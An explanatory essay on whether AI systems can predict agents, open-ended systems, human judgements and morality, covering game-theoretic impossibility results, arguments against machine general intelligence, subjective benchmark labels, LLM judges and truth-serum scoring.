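Voters respond to a forecast but don't usually try to predict the forecaster, whereas rivals in business or war try to predict each other. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) studies this with a game called matching pennies. Ann and Ben each place a coin heads or tails up at the same time. Ann wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ.

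If the prize is always a dollar, each player's best strategy is to choose at random with equal chances. Neither can predict the other's next move, but both can correctly predict its probabilities. Foster and Young then changed the prizes to snacks and drinks that depend on how the coins land, such as an ice cream if both are heads and a milkshake if both are tails. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

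If Ann predicts that Ben will probably play tails, she will play tails for certain. If Ben is good at predicting Ann, he will foresee this and play heads, so her prediction will be wrong. The players could avoid this only if at least one of them chose at random. But a perfectly rational player chooses at random only when both options look exactly equally good. The chance of an exact tie is zero, because the record of past moves allows only a limited number of predictions, while how much a player likes milkshakes could take any value in a range. So in every round, at least one player predicts badly.

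This simple version assumes that players think only about the current round. Foster and Young proved a similar result for players who plan ahead. In some games of this kind, at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever learning method they use. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had earlier proved that players do learn to predict each other if each starts by giving some probability, however small, to the other's actual strategy. John Nachbar replied that this condition is hard to meet in practice, because responding to a prediction tends to produce strategies that nobody had considered.

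The proof depends on players switching completely to whichever option looks even slightly better. The theorem also allows one player to predict well as long as the other doesn't, as a machine might with a person who couldn't predict it. Foster and Young note that an outside observer may find regular patterns in the players' average behaviour even when the players can't predict each other.

### Are machines more constrained than people?

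Keeping forecasts private avoids much of this, but only if nobody acts on them in a way that affects the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two examples from hospitals, where staff act on forecasts that are never published. A model may predict that a patient will probably be readmitted within weeks, so nurses arrange extra care and the patient stays well. Another model may predict that a patient will die, so doctors withdraw treatment and the patient dies. In the records, the first forecast looks wrong although it helped, and the second looks right although it may have caused the death.

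Either model would be more useful if it predicted what would happen with treatment and what would happen without it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a way to estimate this by recording each past forecast and using it as an extra input when predicting the outcome. This works if, for instance, the forecasts were partly random, because similar patients will then have received different ones. If the forecast always followed smoothly from the patient's other data, it may be impossible to separate its effect from theirs. Lack of suitable data is a serious obstacle, but it isn't a limit on what any model could achieve.

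Machines have some advantages over people here. Where it is ethical, an AI system that makes thousands of forecasts a day can vary them slightly at random and measure the response, which a newspaper columnist who makes ten a year can't do. A machine could also compute a forecast that accounts for the responses of many groups at once, although the complexity results mean that this is sometimes too hard even for a very fast computer.

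An AI system's main disadvantage here is its reach. Morgenstern already recognised that a monopoly forecaster has more effect than one among many. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe performative power, the largest average change a company could cause in people's data by changing its algorithm. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and personalised predictions increase it. Two companies offering identical services have none, because users can leave as soon as either tries to steer them. A widely used AI system would therefore disturb its own forecasts more than an individual expert would, but would also have more power to make them come true.

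Prediction may be harder still when machines predict each other. If rival firms all use systems that are good at this, the situation starts to resemble matching pennies, and improving every system equally need not make any of them more accurate about its rivals. That would limit how well they predict one another, but it gives no reason to expect the limit to be near human ability. Systems also differ in how much their predictions change the outcome. An investment system that trades in small amounts and publishes nothing would have little effect on prices, but a navigation service that sends most of a city's drivers down the same road would regularly have to account for its own effect on traffic.

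## Open-ended systems and the claim that machines cannot model them

An open-ended system keeps producing kinds of things and events that nobody could have listed beforehand. Technology and living species are common examples, and societies also behave this way over longer periods. People who forecast turnout, traffic or bank runs, by contrast, know the possible outcomes in advance, such as whether a bank will fail or survive. Some writers argue that no machine can model an open-ended system adequately, and that machines will therefore never match people, who manage to live in one.

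### Forecasting without a list of outcomes

Assigning a probability requires a list of possible outcomes. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain has divided tomorrow into two outcomes, rain and no rain, whose chances add up to 100%. Even in a chaotic system such as the pinball table, a forecaster knows every position the ball could reach.

Suppose that in 1990 a city asked a forecaster what the main new danger to pedestrians would be in 30 years. The forecaster might have given bicycles a 50% chance, skateboards 40% and "something else" 10%. If the answer turned out to be rented electric scooters, "something else" was correct. The 10% may also have been well calibrated, if about one in ten such lists had missed the answer in the past. The city could have used it to justify keeping some money in reserve, but not to work out what to expect.

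New evidence wouldn't have helped much either. To revise the 10% after reading that batteries were getting cheaper, the forecaster would have had to judge how likely cheaper batteries were if "something else" was the answer, which depends on what the something else is.

Once someone has thought of electric scooters, forecasts about them are easy to score. The question "Will scooters injure more pedestrians than bicycles in 2020?" has two possible answers, and anyone can compute a Brier score for a forecast. But the score covers only the questions people thought to ask, so a forecaster can have an excellent record and still miss the most important development of the period.

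### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that new knowledge made history unpredictable. He was attacking what he called historicism, the view that social scientists can discover where history is heading. Mises Wire sets out his argument in three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational methods, how knowledge will grow.
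3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

The second step matters most. A chemist who could already write down the formula of next year's best battery would have discovered it this year.

This rules out predicting what a discovery will contain, but not predicting how fast a field will advance. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Moore's law, the regular improvement of computer chips. Companies could plan around faster chips without knowing which inventions would make them possible. Popper himself accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions.

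Popper's argument about the limits of prediction applies equally to people and machines. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his statement that no predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results.

Machines may even have an advantage over people, because a fast researcher can sometimes predict what a slower one will discover. If an AI system finds a battery formula in March that human chemists wouldn't find until December, it can predict their discovery in April. It still couldn't predict its own discoveries of the following year. If AI systems did most of the world's research, they might find their future as hard to predict as we find ours.

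### New uses for old things

A different argument does claim that living things have an ability that machines lack. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, base it on affordances, which are the opportunities and obstacles that an organism's surroundings present to it. A step can be climbed, for instance, and a locked door prevents entry. Their reasoning is roughly this:

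1. General intelligence requires finding and using new affordances.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can only combine and draw conclusions from the categories it starts with.
4. So an algorithm can't find a use that those categories don't already imply.
5. Organisms can.

Therefore no algorithm can have general intelligence.

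Their main example is an engine block. It was designed to drive a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight or a wine rack, and someone could crack a coconut on one of its corners. Knowing that it makes a good paperweight doesn't reveal that it can open coconuts. A program that used evidence to design better paperweights would never discover this use either, because it would have no starting probability for it.

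Roli and colleagues then imagine a robot that has to open a coconut with an engine block as its only tool. By moving at random, it might bump into the block and detect that the corner is hard and sharp. But it wouldn't recognize that the hard, sharp corner matters for the task and that the block's ability to slide left does not. If the solution takes several steps and none brings visible progress, the robot has no sign that it is getting closer. They conclude that it could succeed only by luck or because a programmer had already supplied the answer.

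The second premise is plausible, and it limits prediction. No one in 1900 could have listed everything people would do with an engine block. The third and fifth premises, which separate machines from organisms, are more doubtful.

One objection to the third is that learning systems form categories that nobody gave them. Roli and colleagues reply that the algorithm and the training data still fix those categories implicitly, and that designers choose the system's goals. They say a chess program's moves follow from its rules even when they surprise its opponent.

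This reply makes the claim very hard to test, because any discovery by a machine could count as implicit in its starting point. A fixed set of symbols need not limit what someone can describe with them. The 26 letters of the alphabet were enough to describe electric scooters when they appeared, and a camera can record the corner of an engine block without having a category for coconut-openers. Roli and colleagues accept that people can always extend a formal model to include a behaviour it had left out. They add that this process would never end, but a system that kept revising its model would be doing what people do.

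They also claim that an AI system's behaviour depends only on its inputs, and not on the history of its own organisation. A commenter in the forum discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* objects that a language model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, are such a history.

The fifth premise is based on a theory about goals. Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that living things make and maintain themselves and can therefore set their own goals, while algorithms can't. This might be true, and the difference would be important, but the robot in the example already has the goal of opening the coconut. It lacks a way to search, as does a hungry chimpanzee that has never seen an engine block. Roli and colleagues describe crows and chimpanzees solving problems of this kind, but they don't show that the animals use a process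 that no algorithm could carry out.

### Systems that mathematics cannot describe

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make a broader claim. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that an AI system equal to human intelligence is "for mathematical reasons impossible". This is the second edition of a book from 2022, and the core argument is the same. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs it from the first edition. In a shortened form, it has four premises:

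1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No such model of a complex system is possible.

Therefore no machine can equal human intelligence.

In this argument, a complex system is one that takes in energy from outside and whose parts change over time. The roles of those parts and the system's boundary with its surroundings also change. The system is chaotic, and it is non-ergodic, which means that the average of one case over a long time differs from the average of many cases at one moment.

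Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, illustrate this with a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large group grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original amount, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about £13,000, because a few players become enormously rich, but a typical player, with 50 wins and 50 losses, has about 52p.

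Someone who knows the rules can calculate all of this, so a non-ergodic process is not necessarily hard to model. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is much simpler than real complex systems, which they think lack recurring patterns. Their more serious concern is that the rules change. A machine-learning system trains on past data, and low error on those data does not guarantee low error if conditions are different when people use it. They hold that conditions in human affairs will always be different.

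They are right that there is no guarantee, as the network trained on Manhattan's shortest taxi routes showed. But the network trained on random routes handled most detours, so a system without a guarantee won't necessarily fail.

One reply to Landgrebe and Smith is that the brain obeys the laws of physics, so a powerful enough computer could simulate it. They answer that this would require an exact description of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy. They argue that nobody could ever obtain this information, though they don't deny that a computer could run the simulation with it. Another reply cites the universal approximation theorem, which states that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. Landgrebe and Smith respond that the theorem assumes a fixed function to approximate, and that it shows a suitable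 network exists but not that training will find it.

Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. Their case is therefore that mathematical models fail for complex systems and that people manage without such models.

### How well do people cope?

In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), Jonathan Simon accepts for the sake of argument that computers can't adequately model open-ended systems, but challenges the claim that people can cope with these systems in a way computers can't. If coping means doing as well as someone with an adequate model of the weather, markets and elections, then people don't cope. They pack both sun cream and an umbrella, and most investors fail to beat the market. If coping means getting by with rules of thumb, people do cope, but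 a computer can also follow rules of thumb. Either way, the comparison doesn't show that people have an ability that computers lack.

Landgrebe and Smith replied that this coping argument was Simon's, not theirs. They agreed that it fails, and suggested repairing it by dropping the idea that the brain is a kind of computer. But the argument was supposed to settle whether the brain is a kind of computer.

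Simon also questions whether a machine has to copy a brain. Nobody could build a model that made every choice a particular person would make, but an artificial mind might be intelligent without matching any individual. Similarly, nobody can predict which houses a hurricane will hit a month from now, but a simulated hurricane can still behave as hurricanes do. He compares this to the drum machines of the 1980s, which people used to make music even though the machines couldn't reproduce all the fine timing of a human drummer.

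Rapaport makes a similar point about self-driving cars. Landgrebe and Smith want the reliability of a mathematical proof, which human drivers don't have. He thinks it matters more whether the cars cause fewer serious accidents in total. Landgrebe and Smith answered that their argument never required a perfect copy. They think nobody understands how even a parrot masters an unfamiliar situation, so nobody knows how to imitate this ability at any level of detail.

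Engineers can produce an ability without first understanding it, which weakens this reply. Developers of current AI systems train a network on examples instead of writing down a model of the brain. They then test what the network can do, often without being able to explain how it does it. The second premise, that emulating the brain is the only way, therefore looks like the weakest of the four.

Rapaport also observes that showing no known mathematics can model a system doesn't show that no possible mathematics can. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof that complex systems are impossible to model. Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) that overcoming the barrier would take a revolution in mathematics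 more significant than the invention of calculus. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either.

### AI systems and new ideas

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on material unlike anything in their training data, and this can be tested. They argue that high test scores don't refute the prediction because the answers often leak into the training data. OpenAI audited 138 programming problems from a widely used test and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests don't prove that machines lack the ability to handle unfamiliar material.

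A model can't rely on leaked answers to solve a problem that nobody had solved. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant field. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, though, the tools were familiar. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

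A later proof seems to have gone further. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture concerns problems too hard to solve exactly in a reasonable time, such as dividing people into two teams so that as many pairs of enemies as possible are on opposite sides. A known fast method always separates at least about 88% of the largest possible number of these pairs. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also solve a vast range of other problems that seem to have no fast solution. According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

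If Moshkovitz is right, this weakens Roli and colleagues' use of mathematical discovery as an example of what algorithms can't do. They describe mathematical discovery as a series of insights, and they say insight is not algorithmic. Either inventing such a construction takes insight, in which case an algorithm has had one, or it doesn't, in which case mathematicians' discoveries are weaker evidence that people have an ability that algorithms lack.

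Mathematics is still a favourable case for machines, because someone had already stated the conjecture and proof checkers provide verifiable rewards for training. Thinking of a new question is a different task. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying in the summer of 2026 that the company's model Astra wasn't "building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures".

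Outside mathematics, Wu and colleagues tested whether AI models could anticipate scientific advances. They collected 4,760 advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, and concentrated on those that appeared after each model's training data ended. Of the six models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best on the first two tasks below, though others beat it on the last two:

| Task | GPT-5.4's result | For comparison |
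|---|---|---|
| Choose from four possible methods the one that led to the advance | 79% correct | 25% by guessing |
| Propose a method without being given options | 5.0 out of 10 overall, and 3.3 for resemblance to the method actually used | |
| Say whether a described advance would happen by a given date | 49% correct | 50% by guessing |
| Say when it would happen | Typically 6.5 months too late | |

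The first two results fit the distinction between listed and unlisted possibilities. GPT-5.4 usually picked the right method from a list, but the methods it proposed itself seldom resembled the right one. A different proposal isn't always a failure, because several methods might work, and in the researchers' scoring the proposals did better on feasibility than on similarity to what happened.

The third result is harder to interpret. Some of the questions described real findings, and others described altered versions that hadn't come true. One real finding was that a type of drug strengthens morphine's pain relief in mice without worsening its side effects on breathing. GPT-5.4 answered "no", partly on the grounds that such a specific result was unlikely to appear by the deadline. Most specific guesses about future research turn out to be wrong, so this reasoning is sensible in ordinary life,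 but 43% of the correct answers in this test were "yes".

The study does not show that people forecast advances better than models do. It compared people with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced even GPT-5.4 with much more capable systems. The models also forecast better when given more information from before the advance, so some of their errors came from lacking knowledge that was already available.

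### A limit where every answer is definite

All these arguments blame the world's openness for the limits of machines. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, proved that there is also a limit in a domain where every question has a definite answer. Their main example is deciding whether a computer program always halts, meaning that it eventually stops whatever input it receives. An AI system may answer or abstain, and they define three properties it might have:

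- It is accurate if, for every question, it either answers correctly or abstains. If it chooses its answers partly at random, every answer it has any chance of giving must be correct.
- It is trusted by a group of people if every member of the group assumes that it is accurate.
- It has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a question, the system has some chance above zero of solving it too.

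The researchers proved that no system can have all three. Their proof adapts the work of Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel. For an AI system A, they construct a program, G, that receives another program, P, and a supposed record of A examining P.

1. G checks whether the record is a genuine run of A that ends with the verdict "P always halts".
2. If it isn't, G stops.
3. If it is, G runs P on the same two inputs, then gives a different output from P's.

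If A is accurate, G always halts, because it runs P only when A has correctly found that P always halts. Anyone who trusts A can therefore prove in a few lines that G always halts. But A can never give that verdict. If it did, someone could feed G a copy of itself and the record of A's verdict. G would then have to give an output different from its own output on those inputs, which is impossible.

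The human advantage here depends on the assumption of trust. If A sometimes makes mistakes, that assumption is false, and the people's proof that G halts rests on it. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that people reason better than machines in general, and they distinguish their result from older arguments that Gödel's work shows that human minds are more than machines. A similar limit applies to people. Ben can correctly say "Ann will never truthfully say this sentence", but Ann can't say it without contradicting herself, and this doesn't show that Ben is cleverer.

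The theorem also concerns the worst case. An accurate and trusted system could fail on G and still solve many problems that no person can. Developers could train a new version to recognise G, but the method that produced G would then produce another program that the new version fails on. Panigrahy and Sharan proved a similar result for systems that give probabilities. It holds even if calibration only requires a stated probability to be within 25 percentage points of the true one. A system that makes occasional mistakes is not accurate by their definition, so the main theorem does not prevent it from solving every problem that people can.

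## When the reference answer is a human judgement

Whether an online comment is toxic depends at least partly on people's opinions, unlike whether a computer program always halts. To measure how well AI systems recognise toxic comments or write helpful answers, developers build benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items with a rule for scoring the responses. For subjects like these, the reference answers usually come from people who rate the items.

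### From ratings to an answer key

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure, in which developers ask several people to label each item and then combine the labels into one, often by majority vote. They train a model on some of the combined labels and test it on the rest. One dataset, from Google's Jigsaw unit, contains 1.8 million comments, each judged for toxicity by four to ten people.

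A majority vote discards the size of the majority. A comment that six out of ten raters call toxic gets the same label as one that all ten call toxic. This hardly matters when nearly everyone agrees, as with whether a photo shows a cat. But in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), raters disagreed in some way on 85% of comments. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of 24,000 tweets in which a majority of raters called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but the vote was unanimous for only 1.3%.

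The result of the vote also doesn't show who disagreed. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) reports that African American and LGBTQ raters found comments in one dataset more toxic than other raters did. If only a few members of these groups rate each comment, the others can outvote them every time. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) warns that models trained on combined labels may reproduce the majority's perspective and fail to reflect people's uncertainty.

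### A 60/40 split

Suppose 60% of a large group of raters call a comment toxic. A researcher picks one rater at random and checks whether an AI system gives the same answer. The system's best answer is "toxic", which matches the rater's 60% of the time. No system can do better without knowing something about the rater.

The researcher can test people the same way, by comparing one random rater with another. Both say "toxic" with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and both say "not toxic" with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so two raters agree only 52% of the time.

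| | Agrees with a random rater | Agrees with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| System that answers "toxic" | 60% | 100% |
| Rater chosen at random | 52% | 60% |

So the system beats the average rater at matching a standard made up entirely of raters' opinions. The raters who said "not toxic" weren't necessarily mistaken, because they were giving their own views rather than guessing other people's. Someone who knew how opinion was divided and was asked to predict another rater's answer could also score 60% by saying "toxic" every time.

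A system can do better still by giving a probability. If it says that the chance of the rater answering "toxic" is *p*, its expected Brier score is:

0.6 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.4 × *p*² = 0.24 + (*p* − 0.6)²

This is lowest when *p* is 0.6, so the best possible expected score is 0.24. Saying 50% would score 0.25, and saying 100% would score 0.40.

The 0.24 is irreducible error only for a system that has no information about the individual rater. Suppose half the raters come from a community where 90% call the comment toxic, and half from one where 30% do. The overall figure is still 60%, but a system with access to each rater's community could predict 90% for the first group and 30% for the second, and its expected score would fall to 0.15.

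*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from 555 Americans of how appropriate it is to do things like laugh at a job interview or read in church. The study combined 37 behaviours with 15 settings to make 555 scenarios. Each participant rated 50 of them from 0 to 9, which gave about 40 ratings per scenario. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 then predicted the average ratings. Its predictions were off by 0.68 points on average, and every participant's ratings were further from the averages than that. Three other models tested later in 2025 each came closer than at least 98% of participants.

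The comparison favours the models, because the researchers asked the models to predict the average rating but asked people for their own ratings. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting what they think the shared norm is. This is plausible, since someone who doesn't mind belching in a lift probably knows that other people do. But the participants weren't asked to predict the average, so the study can't show how well they would have done.

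The models also made some large errors. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.7, while the human average was 6.4, perhaps because people were thinking of hymn books and prayers. The models tended to err in the same direction as one another. They outperformed nearly every individual but could still have improved a good deal.

### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement is noise. Raters misread a comment, click the wrong button or answer differently on another day. Gordon and colleagues estimated how often this happens from about 100,000 cases in the Jigsaw data where someone had rated the same comment again. If a rater departs from their usual answer with probability *f*, two of their answers will differ with probability:

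2 × *f* × (1 − *f*)

On comments with splits close to 60/40, raters contradicted themselves 29% of the time, so *f* is about 0.18. After correcting for this noise, the split in raters' usual answers is about 65/35, which is still not a consensus.

The researchers then imagined a program that always predicts the majority's label, and calculated how often it would match each rater's usual answer:

| Task | Highest possible accuracy |
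|---|---|
| Choose the meaning of a word in a sentence | 99.7% |
| Name the object in a small photo | 91.1% |
| Rate the adult content of a web page | 79.5% |
| Judge whether an article is credible | 62.6% |

The program would score 100% on all four tasks against the majority labels. For toxicity, the researchers measured a real model's ROC AUC, the chance that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one. The model scored 0.97 against the majority labels but only 0.73 against individual raters' usual answers.

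Unclear instructions can also cause raters to disagree. Raters who are asked whether a comment is toxic may not know whether to count an insult that the writer is only quoting. Collecting more ratings would not resolve this confusion, but a clearer question might. However, Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving raters a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement.

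Finally, people who understand the question and answer it consistently may have different views, as two diners may about sushi. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses "variation" rather than "disagreement" for plausible differences in labels, because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be valid.

More data can average out noise but can't remove real disagreement, only measure it more precisely. If people are split 60/40 on whether something is toxic, the share of "toxic" answers will typically be off by about 15 percentage points with ten raters and about 1.5 with 1,000. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a statistical model that separates what each rater believes, their "individual ground truth", from how reliably they express it. With enough ratings from each person, such a model could predict individuals' answers well, but someone would still have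 to decide whose answers should count.

### When an AI system is the judge

Companies increasingly use one language model to rate the output of another because this is faster than using people. They usually choose the model whose ratings best match human ones. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* how this way of choosing can go wrong when a rater thinks more than one answer is reasonable, which they call rating indeterminacy. Most rating tasks still force people to choose one answer.

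Two groups of raters can then look identical when their views are very different:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Think only "toxic" is reasonable | 60% | 20% |
| Think only "not toxic" is reasonable | 40% | 0% |
| Think both are reasonable | 0% | 80% |
| Choose "toxic" when forced to pick one | 60% | 60% |
| Accept "toxic" as a reasonable answer | 60% | 100% |

In group B, half the people who accept both answers pick "toxic". Suppose a website removes any comment that at least 70% of raters could reasonably call toxic. It should remove the comment if its users are like group B and keep it if they are like group A, but the forced choices don't show which group the users resemble. Guerdan and colleagues proved that forced choices show what raters would accept only if the options cover every case, for example by including "maybe" for people who accept both answers.

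One study compared nine commercial language models as judges on 11 tasks, including rating toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Each model answered both by choosing a single answer and by listing every answer it considered reasonable. The study then measured how well each judge would do a practical job, such as filtering out the outputs people would. Judges chosen by the usual method, which compares single answers, performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by comparing all the acceptable answers. In an earlier version of the study with eight models, the best judge of toxicity ranked second to last under the usual method.

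The human raters had each been made to pick a single answer, so the researchers had to simulate which other answers the raters would have accepted, using a range of assumptions. The experiments therefore show how badly the usual method could mislead a company, but not how often it does. A company could find out by asking raters both for their single choice and for every answer they would accept. In the simulations, doing this for 100 items worked almost as well as doing it for all of them.

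### Does a score measure what its name suggests?

A toxicity benchmark may measure something other than toxicity, even if everyone accepts its answer key. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence of construct validity.

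Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, compare benchmarks to intelligence tests. A score directly shows only how a model did on particular items, and each broader conclusion requires further assumptions. They illustrate this with ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photos into 1,000 categories:

1. To conclude that a model would do as well on new photos of the same sort, researchers must assume that the test photos are a large enough random sample and that developers haven't tuned the model to them.
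2. To extend the conclusion to other image benchmarks, they must assume that changing the photos, categories or scoring rule would make little difference.
3. To extend it to image classification in general, they must assume that the benchmark's categories, photos and scoring rule represent that task well.

When another team rebuilt the test set with new photos, models did 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. The third conclusion also has problems, because each photo has only one official label although about 20% have several plausible ones. The benchmark compensates by allowing five guesses. But a model that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" gets full marks for a photo of a miniature schnauzer, while another could make five sensible guesses about the dog and the street behind it and get none. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet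 is better evidence of how models rank than of how accurate they are in general.

Claims of superhuman performance need this kind of scrutiny too. If a system matches the majority label on toxic comments more often than individual raters do, it is better at predicting the majority. To conclude that it is a better judge of toxicity, someone would have to argue that the majority's opinion determines what is toxic.

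Researchers can also test construct validity statistically, because two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models in a similar order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Bias benchmarks often ranked the models quite differently from one another, as did benchmarks for refusing harmful requests. Knowledge benchmarks and reasoning benchmarks are supposed to measure different abilities, but they ranked the models very similarly.

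When Desai and colleagues scored BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, by accuracy, its rankings were more like those on reasoning tests than those on other bias tests. One BBQ question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A model might say "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and its score doesn't distinguish the two. The researchers caution that a weak correlation between benchmarks doesn't prove that either is badly made, since a concept like bias may have several parts.

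### Paying for honesty without an answer key

Ratings are useful only if people report what they think. A researcher with an answer key can pay people for correct answers, but when there is no key, paying them for agreeing with the majority would encourage them to hide unusual opinions. In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum to get around this problem.

Each person gives their own answer and predicts how everyone else's answers will be divided. As *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) explains, people earn points for accurate predictions and for choosing an answer that is more common than the group predicted. An answer that 50% of people give earns a high score if the average prediction was 25%, and a low one if it was 75%. The score for an answer is:

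log(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

The method works because people's own opinions are evidence about other people's. Suppose raters know that either 60% or 20% of people will find a comment toxic, and at first consider these equally likely. A rater who reads it and finds it toxic now thinks the 60% figure is three times as likely as the 20% one, and so predicts that 50% of people will say "toxic". A rater who doesn't find it toxic predicts 33%. If everyone else answers honestly, the scores are:

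| | If 60% find it toxic | If 20% find it toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Score for answering "toxic" | +0.34 | −0.59 |
| Score for answering "not toxic" | −0.34 | +0.24 |

These figures use natural logarithms and a geometric average of the predictions. The rater who finds the comment toxic gives the first column a 75% chance, so they expect to score 0.11 by being honest and −0.19 by lying. The other rater gives it a 33% chance, so they expect 0.05 for honesty and −0.28 for lying. Neither the raters nor the researcher have to know which answer is correct.

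There is some evidence that this works in practice. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), a review of survey methods, cites a study suggesting that the truth serum gets more truthful answers than asking people to swear a solemn oath.

The guarantee assumes a large group, and each person does best by being honest only if the others are honest too. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that dishonest equilibria also exist, in which people may score at least as high. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the method to language models, mentions another weakness that Prelec identified. If everyone already knows how opinion is divided, the predicted shares equal the actual ones, and every answer, honest or not, scores log(1) = 0.

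Even when all the conditions hold, the truth serum rewards people for reporting their opinions honestly, whether or not they are right. If most raters take a sarcastic comment literally, the honest ones will report that misreading, and the method may reward them for it.

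## Could a model of morality be accurate?

A model of morality could predict what people believe is right or what is actually right. Researchers can check predictions about beliefs by asking people, and paying for honest answers can reveal what they think about an issue such as euthanasia. But those answers don't show whether people's views are correct. What is right may be a separate fact from what people believe, and philosophers disagree about whether any such facts exist. If they don't, a system could be extremely accurate about moral opinion, but there would be no further moral facts for it to predict.

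### Predicting what people think is right

Delphi, a language model from 2021, answered moral questions about everyday life. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes training it on 1.7 million judgements by crowdworkers, taken from existing datasets. Critics replied in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that even if the training went well, Delphi's answers would only resemble a poll of the people who supplied the data.

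MedEthEx, an earlier program for doctors, had the same limitation on a smaller scale. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, a single medical ethicist trained it on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, she rated how strongly four duties applied, including respect for the patient's autonomy and avoiding harm, and said which response was right. The program searched for a rule that fit all her verdicts. It needed one definite verdict per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Even a perfect version would have given doctors only the advice that one ethicist would give.

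Predicting moral opinion is also harder than a high correlation can make it look. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a comparison between two older models' predictions and the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 situations. The predictions correlated strongly with the ratings but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations. This can happen because correlation ignores some kinds of error. If people rate three acts at 2, 5 and 8 out of 10 and a model predicts 0, 5 and 10, the correlation is perfect, yet two of the predictions are off by two points. Newer models may do better, as GPT-4.5 did with social norms, but they would still only be predicting opinion.

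### What would make a moral claim correct?

Suppose Jane says that eating meat is wrong and Eric denies it. Philosophers have five main accounts of what, if anything, would make Jane or Eric right.

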